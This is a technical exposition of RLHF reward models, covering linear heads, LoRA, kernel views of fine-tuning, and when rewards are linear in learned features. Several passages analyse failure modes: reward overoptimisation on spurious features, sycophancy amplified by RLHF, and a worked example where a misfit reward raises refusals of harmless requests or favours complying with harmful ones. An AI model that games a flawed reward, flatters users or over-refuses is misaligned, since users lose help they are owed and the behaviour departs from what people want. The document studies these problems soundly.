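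Suppose the true score equals a single feature, u₁ + u₂, and the training inputs vary only u₁. The pretrained M is (1, 1), and the correct head is θ = 1. Fitting the head alone finds θ = 1, which gives zero training error and the correct score for every input. Fine-tuning M and θ together in very small steps from θ = 0 also gives zero training error, but it ends with M = (1.27, 1) and θ = 0.79, so an input of (0, 1) scores 0.79 instead of 1. Starting from θ = 2, fine-tuning again reaches zero training error but ends with M = (0.55, 1) and θ = 1.82, and the same input scores 1.82.

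Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for such linear networks. When the pretrained features are nearly perfect and new inputs vary in directions missing from the training data, fine-tuning from a random head produces an error on those inputs that stays above a lower bound throughout training, so stopping early does not help. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than a linear head on inputs like the training data, because it can correct the features.

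### Fitting the head first

The remedy is to fit the head on frozen features, then fine-tune the head and backbone together. In the example above, the fitted head leaves no error, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features some error remains, but the gradients now reach the backbone through a θ that has already been fitted. The extra stage takes little compute. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches.

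| Method | Images like the training data | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The accuracy figures fit the theory well, but direct measurements of the features fit it less well. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, or 89% as far, whereas in the simple network the features of unfamiliar images may not move at all. Head-first training moved both kinds of features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, which probably explains more of its advantage than the small difference between familiar and unfamiliar images does. Ordinary fine-tuning beat the frozen features when the new images closely resembled the old ones or the pretrained features were poor.

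Reward models face a similar shift, since reinforcement learning changes the responses they have to score. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) ran the closest later test on language models, using RoBERTa-Base on 13 text-classification datasets. Head-first training again beat ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and it moved the features less. It also helped with LoRA. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one text implies another, LoRA moved the features by an average distance of 10.6 when training started from a random head and 4.6 when it started from a fitted one. These measurements also confirm that φ moves under LoRA.

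Tomihari and Sato also attribute the method's success to the much larger weights of the fitted head. On RTE, the length of the head's weight vector grew from 0.8 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.8. A change in the features affects the score in proportion to the size of the head, so with a large head the features need to change only slightly to correct an error. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

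When a reward model's training comparisons are nearly separable, the quadratic penalty λ largely determines the size of the fitted head, and therefore how far later fine-tuning moves the backbone. A large head can also make predicted probabilities too extreme. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 64 percentage points after head-first training and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. A developer who rescales the rewards this way also has to reconsider η before reinforcement learning.

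### When fine-tuning is almost linear

If training moves the parameters only slightly, even a fine-tuned reward model is nearly linear, though in different features. Let w stand for all the trained parameters at their starting values and Δ for the change that training makes. A first-order expansion gives

r(x, y; w + Δ) ≈ r(x, y; w) + ψ(x, y)·Δ,

where ψ(x, y) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, taken at w. The approximate reward is linear in Δ, with ψ as a fixed feature map. Fitting Δ to comparisons is then logistic regression again, with the differences in ψ as inputs and the starting reward gap as a known offset, and the loss is convex. The products ψ(x, y)·ψ(x′, y′) form the neural tangent kernel, which determines how far a training step on one response changes the score of another.

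For a reward θ·φ(x, y) with a trainable backbone, the gradient with respect to θ is φ itself, and the gradient with respect to the backbone's weights is Jᵀθ, where J contains the derivatives of φ. The kernel therefore has two parts:

φ·φ′ + (Jᵀθ)·(J′ᵀθ).

Tomihari and Sato use this split in their analysis. Training the head alone involves only the left-hand term, and the other term comes from changes in the features.

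The map ψ thus contains φ but is far larger. For full fine-tuning of Gemma 2B, ψ has about 2.5 billion entries and φ has 2,048, so bounds that grow with the number of features are much weaker for ψ. The map ψ also draws on every layer and depends on the starting head, so two random heads give different feature maps on the same backbone. Because a reward can be linear in ψ without being linear in φ, evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear is not evidence for linear realisability in φ.

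On CB, another small dataset of sentence pairs, Tomihari and Sato made predictions directly from the kernels. The φ part alone classified 79.2% of test examples correctly. The full tangent kernel classified 86.3% correctly when computed after fitting the head, but only 79.8% with a random head. With so few examples, the 7-point gain is only suggestive, but it agrees with the other evidence that useful information lies outside φ.

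Evci and colleagues use the same expansion to justify Head2Toe. They show that after small changes to the network's weights, the new output is the old one plus a weighted sum of the activations in all layers. But the coefficients in that sum depend on the input. A linear head on all the activations uses the same coefficients for every input, so it can copy fine-tuning well only when the coefficients in the sum vary little from one input to the next.

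LoRA departs from linearity in an additional way. Its correction BA is bilinear, meaning linear in B for a fixed A and linear in A for a fixed B, but not linear in both together. Doubling both matrices quadruples the correction. Since B starts at zero, the correction after training is

BA = ΔB·A₀ + ΔB·ΔA,

where A₀ is the random starting value and ΔB and ΔA are the changes. Near the start, the product ΔB·ΔA is negligible, and LoRA behaves like a linear model in B with fixed random A₀. If B and A were single numbers with A₀ = 1, moving B to 0.1 and A to 1.1 would give a correction of 0.11, and the linear part would account for 0.10 of it. Moving B to 2 and A to 3 would give 6, and the linear part would account for only 2. A product of two trained quantities also makes the loss non-convex, as in the earlier example with a reward gap of θw.

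Tomihari and Sato prove that, near the start of training, LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning in the simple network Kumar and colleagues studied, except that the feature-movement part is multiplied by a constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where r is the rank and ε is the allowed error. When r is below 38, this bound is negative for every ε, so the theorem gives no guarantee at the common rank of 8. In their measurements on RoBERTa, however, the feature-movement parts of the two kernels had similar shapes.

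Whether real fine-tuning stays in this regime depends on the setup. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that training often followed the kernel's predictions when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. That phrasing reuses the pretrained output layer, so the network starts with a sensible way of answering. Reward-model developers instead replace the output layer with a new head. They also train on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, while Malladi and colleagues set out to explain how models can learn from a few dozen examples.

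Tomihari and Sato's figures suggest that LoRA with a random head can leave the kernel regime. At the start of training on CB, feature movement accounted for 0.04% of the output change the kernel predicted, so training should have affected almost only the head. Yet on RTE the features ended up far from where they started. The two measurements come from different datasets, so they do not settle the question. Developers could check a reward model by computing ψ·Δ after training and comparing it with the actual change in scores.

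### LoRA reward models against full fine-tuning

Developers choose LoRA because it uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and loses little accuracy. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic early comparison of the two methods for reward models in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They attached LoRA to the attention matrices of Google's PaLM 2 models, now several generations old. The table gives accuracies for PaLM 2 S, the largest version they trained.

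| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Operating an app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |

Averaged over the four tasks, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 4 both reached 82.9%, and rank 1 was less than 2 points behind. Rank 16 did worse than rank 4, so much of the variation between ranks is probably noise. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, LoRA was 1 to 2 points behind full fine-tuning on the three text tasks and ahead on the app-operation task. Sidahmed and colleagues did not test a frozen backbone. In the comparison by Yang, Ding and colleagues described earlier, LoRA was 4 to 8 points more accurate than a frozen Gemma 2B on new pairs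 from the training collection.

LoRA saves much less computation than freezing. Training the reward models with LoRA took 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. The savings are limited because every training step still needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and φ changes after each step, so features can't be computed once and reused. LoRA helps most with storing many models. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 separate copies. But scoring one response under 100 LoRA reward models takes 100 passes through the network, while 100 linear heads can share a single pass.

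Newer work still combines LoRA with a linear scoring layer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), ten language models trained this way on HH-RLHF all scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which guessing gives 0.5. Adding four simple measurements to the head's input (length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. All four can be computed from text already in the network's input, so adapting φ with LoRA had evidently not made them fully available to the head. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, so it does not show whether that would have made them available.

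It is less clear how well small updates work on very large preference datasets. When Ben-Zaken and colleagues varied the amount of training data on a question-answering task, bias-only tuning did better than full fine-tuning with little data and worse with more. LoRA has more capacity than bias-only tuning, and a higher rank increases it further, but the PaLM 2 results give little evidence about training on tens of millions of pairs, as Skywork's developers did.

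A developer can combine LoRA's accuracy with a fixed φ by splitting the comparisons into two parts. The developer trains the backbone with LoRA on the first part, adds BA to the weights, freezes the result and fits a new linear head on the second part. Because φ is fixed before the second stage, fitting the head is a convex problem, the feature vectors can be stored, and the theory of linear rewards applies provided that the reward is close to linear in the new φ. ArmoRM was built in a similar way, but with a fully fine-tuned backbone. With this split, neither stage can use all the comparisons, and the fine-tuning takes as much compute as training an ordinary LoRA reward model on the same number of pairs.

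## Linear realisability: what the assumption says and how it fails

If fine-tuning is followed by fitting a new linear head, the theory applies again only when people's reward is close to linear in the fine-tuned features. Linear realisability is the exact form of this condition, where the reward is exactly linear in the features. Whether it holds depends on people's preferences as well as the network.

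### The exact assumption

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward, the one that produces people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model. Linear realisability holds for a fixed φ if some θ* satisfies

r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y) for every prompt x and every response y.

Theorems usually add two bounds, ‖φ(x, y)‖ ≤ L and ‖θ*‖ ≤ B. Zhu and colleagues state both, and Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, set L to 1. Only the product LB matters, because dividing the features by L and multiplying the weights by L leaves every score unchanged. Two rewards can then differ by at most 2LB. With LB = 1, the better response wins at most 88% of the time, and a win rate of 99% needs LB of at least 2.3. The bound on φ is a mild assumption, since a final normalisation layer already limits the length of the vector, but the bound on θ* limits how strong people's preferences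 can be.

The assumption must hold for every response, including those that nobody has labelled. For comparisons, it is enough that r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) depends only on the prompt, because b(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. But b(x) matters when a constraint depends on the level of reward. Latham and Moharrami maximise one group's reward while keeping a protected group's expected reward above a fixed minimum. Adding b(x) to the protected group's reward changes no comparison, but it can change whether a policy meets the minimum. They therefore need a calibrated reward scale, or a minimum relative to the reference policy.

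### Weaker claims that sound similar

A linear head is a choice of architecture, and fitting it returns some θ whether or not the true reward is linear in φ, just as a straight line can be fitted to points on a curve. Latham and Moharrami point out that φ may come from a frozen neural encoder, but that "a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability". They add that if the assumption is false, the resulting error need not vanish with more preference data.

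Good average accuracy is also a weaker condition than realisability. Suppose a head scores 99% of responses correctly and greatly overrates the other 1%. At least one of 64 independent samples will be overrated 47% of the time, and best-of-64 will then return an overrated one.

Realisability is most often confused with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in their hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is well supported, with directions found for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but finding a direction for one concept is little evidence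 that another concept has one.

Even the strong version would not guarantee that rewards are linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from reading them out linearly, and proves that nonlinear read-outs can achieve more than linear ones. And if a linear head could read every relevant concept perfectly, people's reward might still depend on how those concepts interact.

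### Where the assumption comes from

Linear rewards entered this field from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) prove that finding the only good action among k actions with unrelated rewards takes (k + 1)/2 tries on average. When each action is a whole response, k is astronomically large. If the reward is linear in d features, each observation also gives information about untried actions.

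In a duelling bandit, the learner sees only which of two actions won. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) gives each action a hidden value that is linear in its features, and leaves more general values to future work. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the analysis of such problems moved from a separate value for each action to linear models and then to general functions. Zhu and colleagues took their convergence result for θ from this literature. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) applies the term "linear realizability" to language-model embeddings and sets both bounds to 1. It explains that efficient learning is impossible without some structure of this kind.

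Theorists adopted linearity because it makes learning tractable, which is not evidence that human preferences are linear in a transformer's last-layer representations.

### The argument for linearity

The argument for the assumption, which Cho and Sun give in a shorter form, is roughly that pretraining on a huge body of text gives φ rich features, and that reward models in practice put a linear head on such features and work. On this argument, people's reward should be approximately linear in φ.

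The best theoretical support for the claim about pretraining comes from Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. They start from the observation that one can often rephrase classification as sentence completion. To classify a film review, append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. They call a task natural if a linear function of the true next-word probabilities solves it with a small loss τ. A language model whose own predictions have an expected loss within δ of the best possible then solves the task linearly with a loss of at most

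τ + √(2W²δ/γ),

where W bounds the classifier's weights and γ measures how common the task's texts are in the pretraining text. The result is about average loss, and the bound can be very loose. With W = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the second term is 4.5, while a classifier that always answers 50% has a logistic loss of 0.69. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for models whose errors are spread more evenly.

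The theorem applies most directly to the predicted probabilities. The extension to φ itself assumes a particular quadratic form for the normalising constant of those probabilities. Under that assumption, φ is linearly related to another set of features that the theorem covers. In GPT-2, the best linear fit between the two sets of features left 18% to 39% of the squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset. A linear classifier on frozen GPT-2 features scored 87.5% on film-review sentiment and 90.7% on news topics, compared with 91.4% and 94.5% with fine-tuning. These results support the claim that pretraining yields rich features, on average and for tasks like these.

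Their idea also suggests a case in which the assumption would hold exactly. A standard transformer's output layer is linear, so the log-odds between two possible next words are linear in the last vector. Suppose a developer appends the question "Is this a good answer?" to every response and takes φ at the end of the question. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then (u_yes − u_no)·φ(x, y), where u_yes and u_no are the output layer's weights for the two words. If those log-odds were proportional to people's reward, θ* would be a multiple of u_yes − u_no, and linear realisability would hold. This condition is demanding, because the log-odds must match both people's ranking of answers and the relative strength of their preferences. It is still much easier to picture than the original assumption. A prompt of this kind raised the accuracy of the frozen GPT-2 classifiers by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

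Reward heads are linear in practice, but this gives little support to the assumption that reward is linear in the pretrained features φ. Developers usually train the backbone too, so the final reward is linear in the learned features φ′ instead. Linearity in learned features doesn't restrict the reward, because any reward function r is linear in the single feature φ′(x, y) = r(x, y), with a weight of 1. A good fine-tuned reward model with a linear head therefore shows that training found suitable features, but not that the pretrained backbone already had them.

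The conclusion also needs more than rich features. It needs features that already contain the combinations people care about.

Lee and colleagues also note that the theory explaining why linear structure arises covers only the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem. The experimental finding fits the earlier results for reward heads on vision-language models.

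### When refusing is right

The following example has perfect features and still breaks the assumption. Let h be +1 if a request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. Let a be +1 if the response refuses and −1 if it complies. The representation is φ = (h, a). People want refusals for harmful requests and only for those, so the true reward is the product

r* = h·a.

The right response scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The gap is 2, and the right response wins 88% of the time.

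When a linear head is fitted to pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer to the same prompt, h cancels and the feature difference is always (0, 2). The head can therefore learn only a single reward gap between refusing and complying, which it applies to every request. If 80% of the prompts in the data are harmful, the refusal is preferred in 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%, of comparisons, and the fitted gap is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99.

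| Harmful prompts in the data | Refusal wins | Learned gap in favour of refusing | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 0.99 | 2 if harmful, −2 if harmless |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 if harmful, −2 if harmless |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 | 2 if harmful, −2 if harmless |

These are the fits with unlimited data. The head in the top row makes the right choice on 80% of prompts like those it was trained on. If only 20% of users' requests are harmful, it makes the right choice on 20% of all their requests.

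Reinforcement learning would pass the error on to the policy. Suppose a reference policy refuses 5% of harmless requests. Training it exactly to the optimum with η = 2 would raise that rate to about 27% under the top row's reward, but lower it to 0.1% under the true reward.

If the product h·a is added as a third feature, a weight of 1 on the product and 0 on a gives the correct gap for both kinds of request, whatever the mix. Learning these weights requires training data that contains both kinds. If every training prompt is harmful, a and h·a are identical, so the comparisons cannot determine how to divide the weight between them.

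A real transformer may well compute such products. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its hidden states could tell black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A disc's colour is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, with each coded ±1. The network had stored whose disc it was, which helped it predict moves. Whether φ contains "refuses a harmful request" as a direction is likewise an empirical question. ArmoRM, described earlier, avoids the question by letting a nonlinear gate change the head's weights from prompt to prompt.

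### A misspecified fit depends on the data

If the assumption holds, θ* minimises the expected loss for every mix of comparisons, and the mix affects only how precisely the data determine θ*. Under misspecification there is no such θ*, and the best fit is a compromise that depends on which comparisons are common.

The policy can change that mix. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and the reference policy refuses half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. The fitted gap is 0. Developers then train the policy on demonstrations of refusing harmful requests, until it refuses 99% of them but still refuses half of the harmless ones. Most pairs of its answers to a harmful request are now two refusals, which give no information about how the head should score refusing. Only 4% of the informative pairs come from harmful requests, so a head fitted to the new policy's answers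 has a gap of −1.75. Optimising the policy against this head would push it back towards complying with harmful requests.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimisation in these terms. They take it that the human reward generally lies outside the class of reward models. With unlimited comparisons, training then converges to the best fit for the initial policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. Their remedy is to refit the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by

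π(y_w | x) π(y_l | x) / (π₀(y_w | x) π₀(y_l | x)),

so that pairs the current policy would produce count more. This needs no new labels, and it improved on standard training for summaries and chatbot answers.

The error bound for the weighted fit grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be very large for text. If two responses have 100 tokens each and the new policy is 5% more likely to produce each token, the weight is about 17,000. Weighting also changes which compromise the fit makes without enlarging the class of rewards. In the refusal example, it would produce the −1.75 head.

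*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a related failure by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part that correlated with approval in the preference data. If that correlation weakens in deployment, optimising the reward can favour responses that score high on the spurious part. In the paper's two-response example, the rate of acceptable answers falls even though the reward predicted preferences in training.

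### When no reward function fits

Linear realisability includes the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which can be false whatever φ is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, each reward gap must equal the log-odds of the result, ln 2, so the three gaps would have to sum to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. But (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) is zero for any rewards. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score.

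Linear realisability can fail even when preferences are not cyclic. Suppose every labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model, but half see a reward gap of 4 between A and B and none between B and C, while the other half see no gap between A and B and a gap of 4 between B and C. In the pooled data, A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time. A single reward matching both rates would imply that A beats C 89% of the time, but A actually wins 98% of the time because every labeller sees a gap of 4 between A and C. Each person's reward can therefore be perfectly linear in φ while no single reward fits the pooled labels, which is another argument for personal heads.

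Fitting a reward to cyclic preferences can even reverse a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with a cycle among four responses, split into two groups of two. One response from group one beats a member of group two 98% of the time, and the average log-odds between the groups favour group one. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives group one the lower average score.

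Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of a reward model into two parts: embedding loss, which arises when φ gives the same vector to responses that people distinguish, and agreement cost, which arises when no scalar reward fits the preferences visible through φ. Refining φ lowers their lower bound on embedding loss but raises their lower bound on agreement cost, because preferences among responses that φ used to treat as identical can now form cycles. They conclude that a richer representation can make the reward model worse, and in their experiments the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

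The conclusion is too strong for a well-fitted head. If the finer representation retains everything in the coarser one, any reward available before is still available, so the best achievable loss cannot rise. A higher total must come from restricting the head or fitting it imperfectly. In the paper's three-response example, distinguishing more responses only moves loss from one part of the decomposition to the other, and the total stays the same. The decomposition does show that better features cannot remove cycles.

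### When the assumption is empty

With enough features, linearity places no constraint on the reward gaps in a finite dataset. If the dataset's n feature differences zᵢ are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n, the equations θ·zᵢ = gᵢ have a solution θ for any gaps gᵢ. A linear model can then reproduce any strengths of preference on those pairs, as well as any labels, as with the separable data described earlier.

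The same can happen in theory. Li, Yi and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that the features of all available responses to a prompt are linearly independent. Any assignment of rewards to those responses is then linear in φ, and linear realisability restricts the rewards only because the same θ* has to work for every prompt. In real language, each prompt has far more possible responses than there are features, so linearity also restricts the rewards within a single prompt.

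### What a small error costs

Exact linearity is implausible, so the effect of small deviations from it matters. Suppose some θ satisfies |r*(x, y) − θ·φ(x, y)| ≤ ε everywhere. A small ε does little harm when predicting comparisons. With ε = 0.1, the predicted reward gap between two responses is off by at most 0.2, so a true preference probability of 50% is predicted as at most 55%.

Choosing the best response is harder. Lattimore and colleagues study a learner that may query the exact reward of any action and must then name a good one. By querying about 4d ln ln d well-chosen actions and fitting θ by least squares, it can always find an action within

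2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. For d = 2,048 that means about 17,000 queries and a shortfall of up to 130ε. An error of 0.01 in the linear approximation could thus cost 1.3 in reward, enough for the best response to beat the chosen one 79% of the time. The factor √d appears because the small errors at the queried actions can line up. The fitted score of a new action is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, and even with the best choice of queries the absolute weights can add up to about √(2d).

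Doing much better can take an infeasible number of queries. A d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many unit vectors, in d, that are all nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose each action has one of these vectors as its features, and one action has a reward of 1 while all the others have 0. Setting θ to the good action's vector gives that action a score of exactly 1 and every other action a score within ε of 0, so the reward is linear up to ε. But the learner can find the good action only by trying actions one at a time. For d = 2,048, guaranteeing a choice within 2ε of the best can take more than 10²⁷ queries. At 10ε the same formula requires only about 6, so the result leaves open what is achievable between 10ε and 130ε.

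These learners receive exact rewards. Comparisons cannot make the task much easier, because a learner with exact rewards could simulate each comparison with two queries. An existing preference dataset may also be far from the best choice of queries, and the errors can then grow by more than √d.

By contrast, in ordinary prediction, where new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying the approximation error. A head can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still be unreliable for picking the best response among all possible ones.

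Errors in the linear assumption can do more harm when decisions are sequential. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks with H steps in which the expected future reward of every policy is linear in the features up to an error of order √(H/d). Finding a near-optimal policy can still take a number of attempts exponential in H, even if the learner knows exactly what each action leads to. Prediction on a fixed distribution stays easy in the paper's examples, but the learner doesn't know in advance on which distribution its predictions need to be accurate. Most theory of RLHF treats a whole response as one action, so H = 1 and this result does not apply. It would become relevant to a model that scores responses token by token.

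### Testing the assumption on a real backbone

Lee and colleagues propose a way to make claims about linear representation falsifiable. The researcher specifies the model, layer, feature, input distribution, loss and tolerance, then tests whether some linear map keeps the expected loss within that tolerance. They caution that the usual significance tests show only that a representation is more linear than a random one. For a reward head, the feature is people's reward, and the tolerance should be small enough for the result to be useful in best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

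The test is simplest when the true reward is known. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) applies it to simulated control tasks, fitting known rewards by linear regression on frozen features of 10,000 recorded steps. In one domain the mean squared error was negligible. For language models, researchers can use a large reward model in place of the human and measure how well a linear function of a frozen φ reproduces its score gaps on new prompts. That would test whether the large model's reward is linear in φ, but the result may not hold for human rewards.

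With human comparisons, one can test linear realisability by fitting a linear and a nonlinear head to the same stored vectors, as Kirin did. It is evidence against the assumption if the nonlinear head predicts clearly better, but a tie is only weak evidence for it, because φ may lack information that both heads need. Repeated labels on the same pairs help in interpreting a tie, because they show how predictable people's choices are.

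Repeated labels can also distinguish a failure of linearity from a failure of the Bradley–Terry model. With 100 labels for each pair among three responses to a prompt, one can add up the log-odds around the cycle. For the cycle described by Dong and colleagues, the sum would be 2.08 with a standard error of 0.37, so 300 labels would reveal it clearly, though a cycle a quarter as strong would need many more.

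The refusal example suggests a check that needs no new labels. Under linear realisability, heads fitted to different kinds of prompts estimate the same θ*, apart from sampling error. A researcher could fit one head to comparisons on harmful requests and another to comparisons on harmless ones, then compare the gaps they predict for the same pairs, using only directions in which both datasets vary. In the example, those gaps are 2 and −2. Because the representations are stored, repeating the check on hundreds of such splits would take little compute.

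All these tests measure error on particular prompts and responses, but the assumption covers every response. The most useful place to look for a failure is therefore among the responses the head ranks highest. A developer can run best-of-N with the fitted head, have people compare the responses it selects with ordinary samples, and check whether the win rates match the head's predictions.

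## What the assumption buys: error bounds for the reward and the policy

If people's reward is linear in the frozen representation, the error in a fitted head's predicted reward gaps provably shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. A policy that uses the head may improve at that rate, at a faster one, or not at all, depending on how developers turn scores into a policy and which responses people have compared.

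### How close the fitted weights come

Let θ̂ be the fitted weights and θ* the true ones. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between them through the difference covariance Σ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)).

Because Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, this distance is the root mean square, over the compared pairs, of (θ̂ − θ*)·zᵢ, the error in the predicted reward gap. With an error of 0.5, a head would predict that one of two responses people find equally good wins 62% of the time.

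Their Lemma 3.1 assumes that ‖φ‖ ≤ L and ‖θ*‖ ≤ B, and that the fit searches only among weights with ‖θ‖ ≤ B. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. This λ changes how one measures the error and has no effect on the fit. It can be zero if Σ is invertible. High confidence adds little to the bound, since log(1/δ) is only 4.6 for δ = 0.01, compared with a d of 2,048 for Gemma 2B.

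The number γ is the smallest value that the curvature factor p(1 − p) can take. The lemma gives it as

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

but the proof has 2LB in place of LB. The proof is right, because reward gaps can be as large as 2LB. Latham and Moharrami also use the version with the factor of 2.

The proof combines curvature and noise. Write Δ for θ̂ − θ*. The loss has a curvature of at least γΣ, so between θ* and θ̂ it changes by at least ∇L(θ*)·Δ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ. But θ̂ minimises the loss, so the change cannot be positive, and therefore

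(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇L(θ*)·Δ.

The fit can thus be far from the truth only if the gradient at the true weights is large. That gradient consists entirely of label noise, as an average of n independent terms with mean zero. If pᵢ is the true win probability in comparison i, the expected squared length of the gradient, measured through Σ⁻¹, is

(1/n) × (mean over i of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ) ≤ d/(4n).

The inequality holds because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and the numbers zᵢᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ average d. Together, the two parts bound the root-mean-square value of ‖Δ‖_Σ by √(d/n)/γ. Zhu and colleagues then use a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms strays from its average, to prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

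### Error outside the covered directions

The lemma bounds the error on pairs like those in the data. For a new pair with feature difference v, the error in the predicted gap is at most

|Δ·v| ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The square root measures how poorly the comparisons cover v. Suppose v has length 1 and is an eigenvector of Σ. If the compared responses typically differ by 1 in that direction, the square root is 1. If they typically differ by 0.1, it is 10. If they never differ in that direction, there is no bound.

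A high-dimensional representation always has some poorly covered directions. Latham and Moharrami show that with features of length 1 and pairs sampled independently from the reference policy, the eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 2. The smallest is therefore at most 2/d, and for d = 2,048 the factor in the worst direction is at least 32. An error bound that holds for every possible response then scales like d/√n instead of √(d/n). Bounds that treat the smallest eigenvalue as a constant omit this dependence on d.

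### One misleading label

A small prediction error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a single prompt and four responses, whose features the table lists. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so response 4 is best. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, and one comparison of responses 2 and 3.

Only that one comparison involves the first feature. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but wins the comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fit gives the first feature the largest positive weight that the limit B = 2 allows, and more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 cannot correct that weight. The table shows this case for n = 10,000, with the second weight at its true value and a lower bound two standard errors below each score.

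| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −3.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A greedy policy returns the response with the highest fitted score, here response 1, and loses 1.0 in reward. Its expected loss is about 0.27 with many comparisons, and the theorem guarantees that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The average prediction error still shrinks as n grows, because the badly predicted pair makes up only 1/n of the data.

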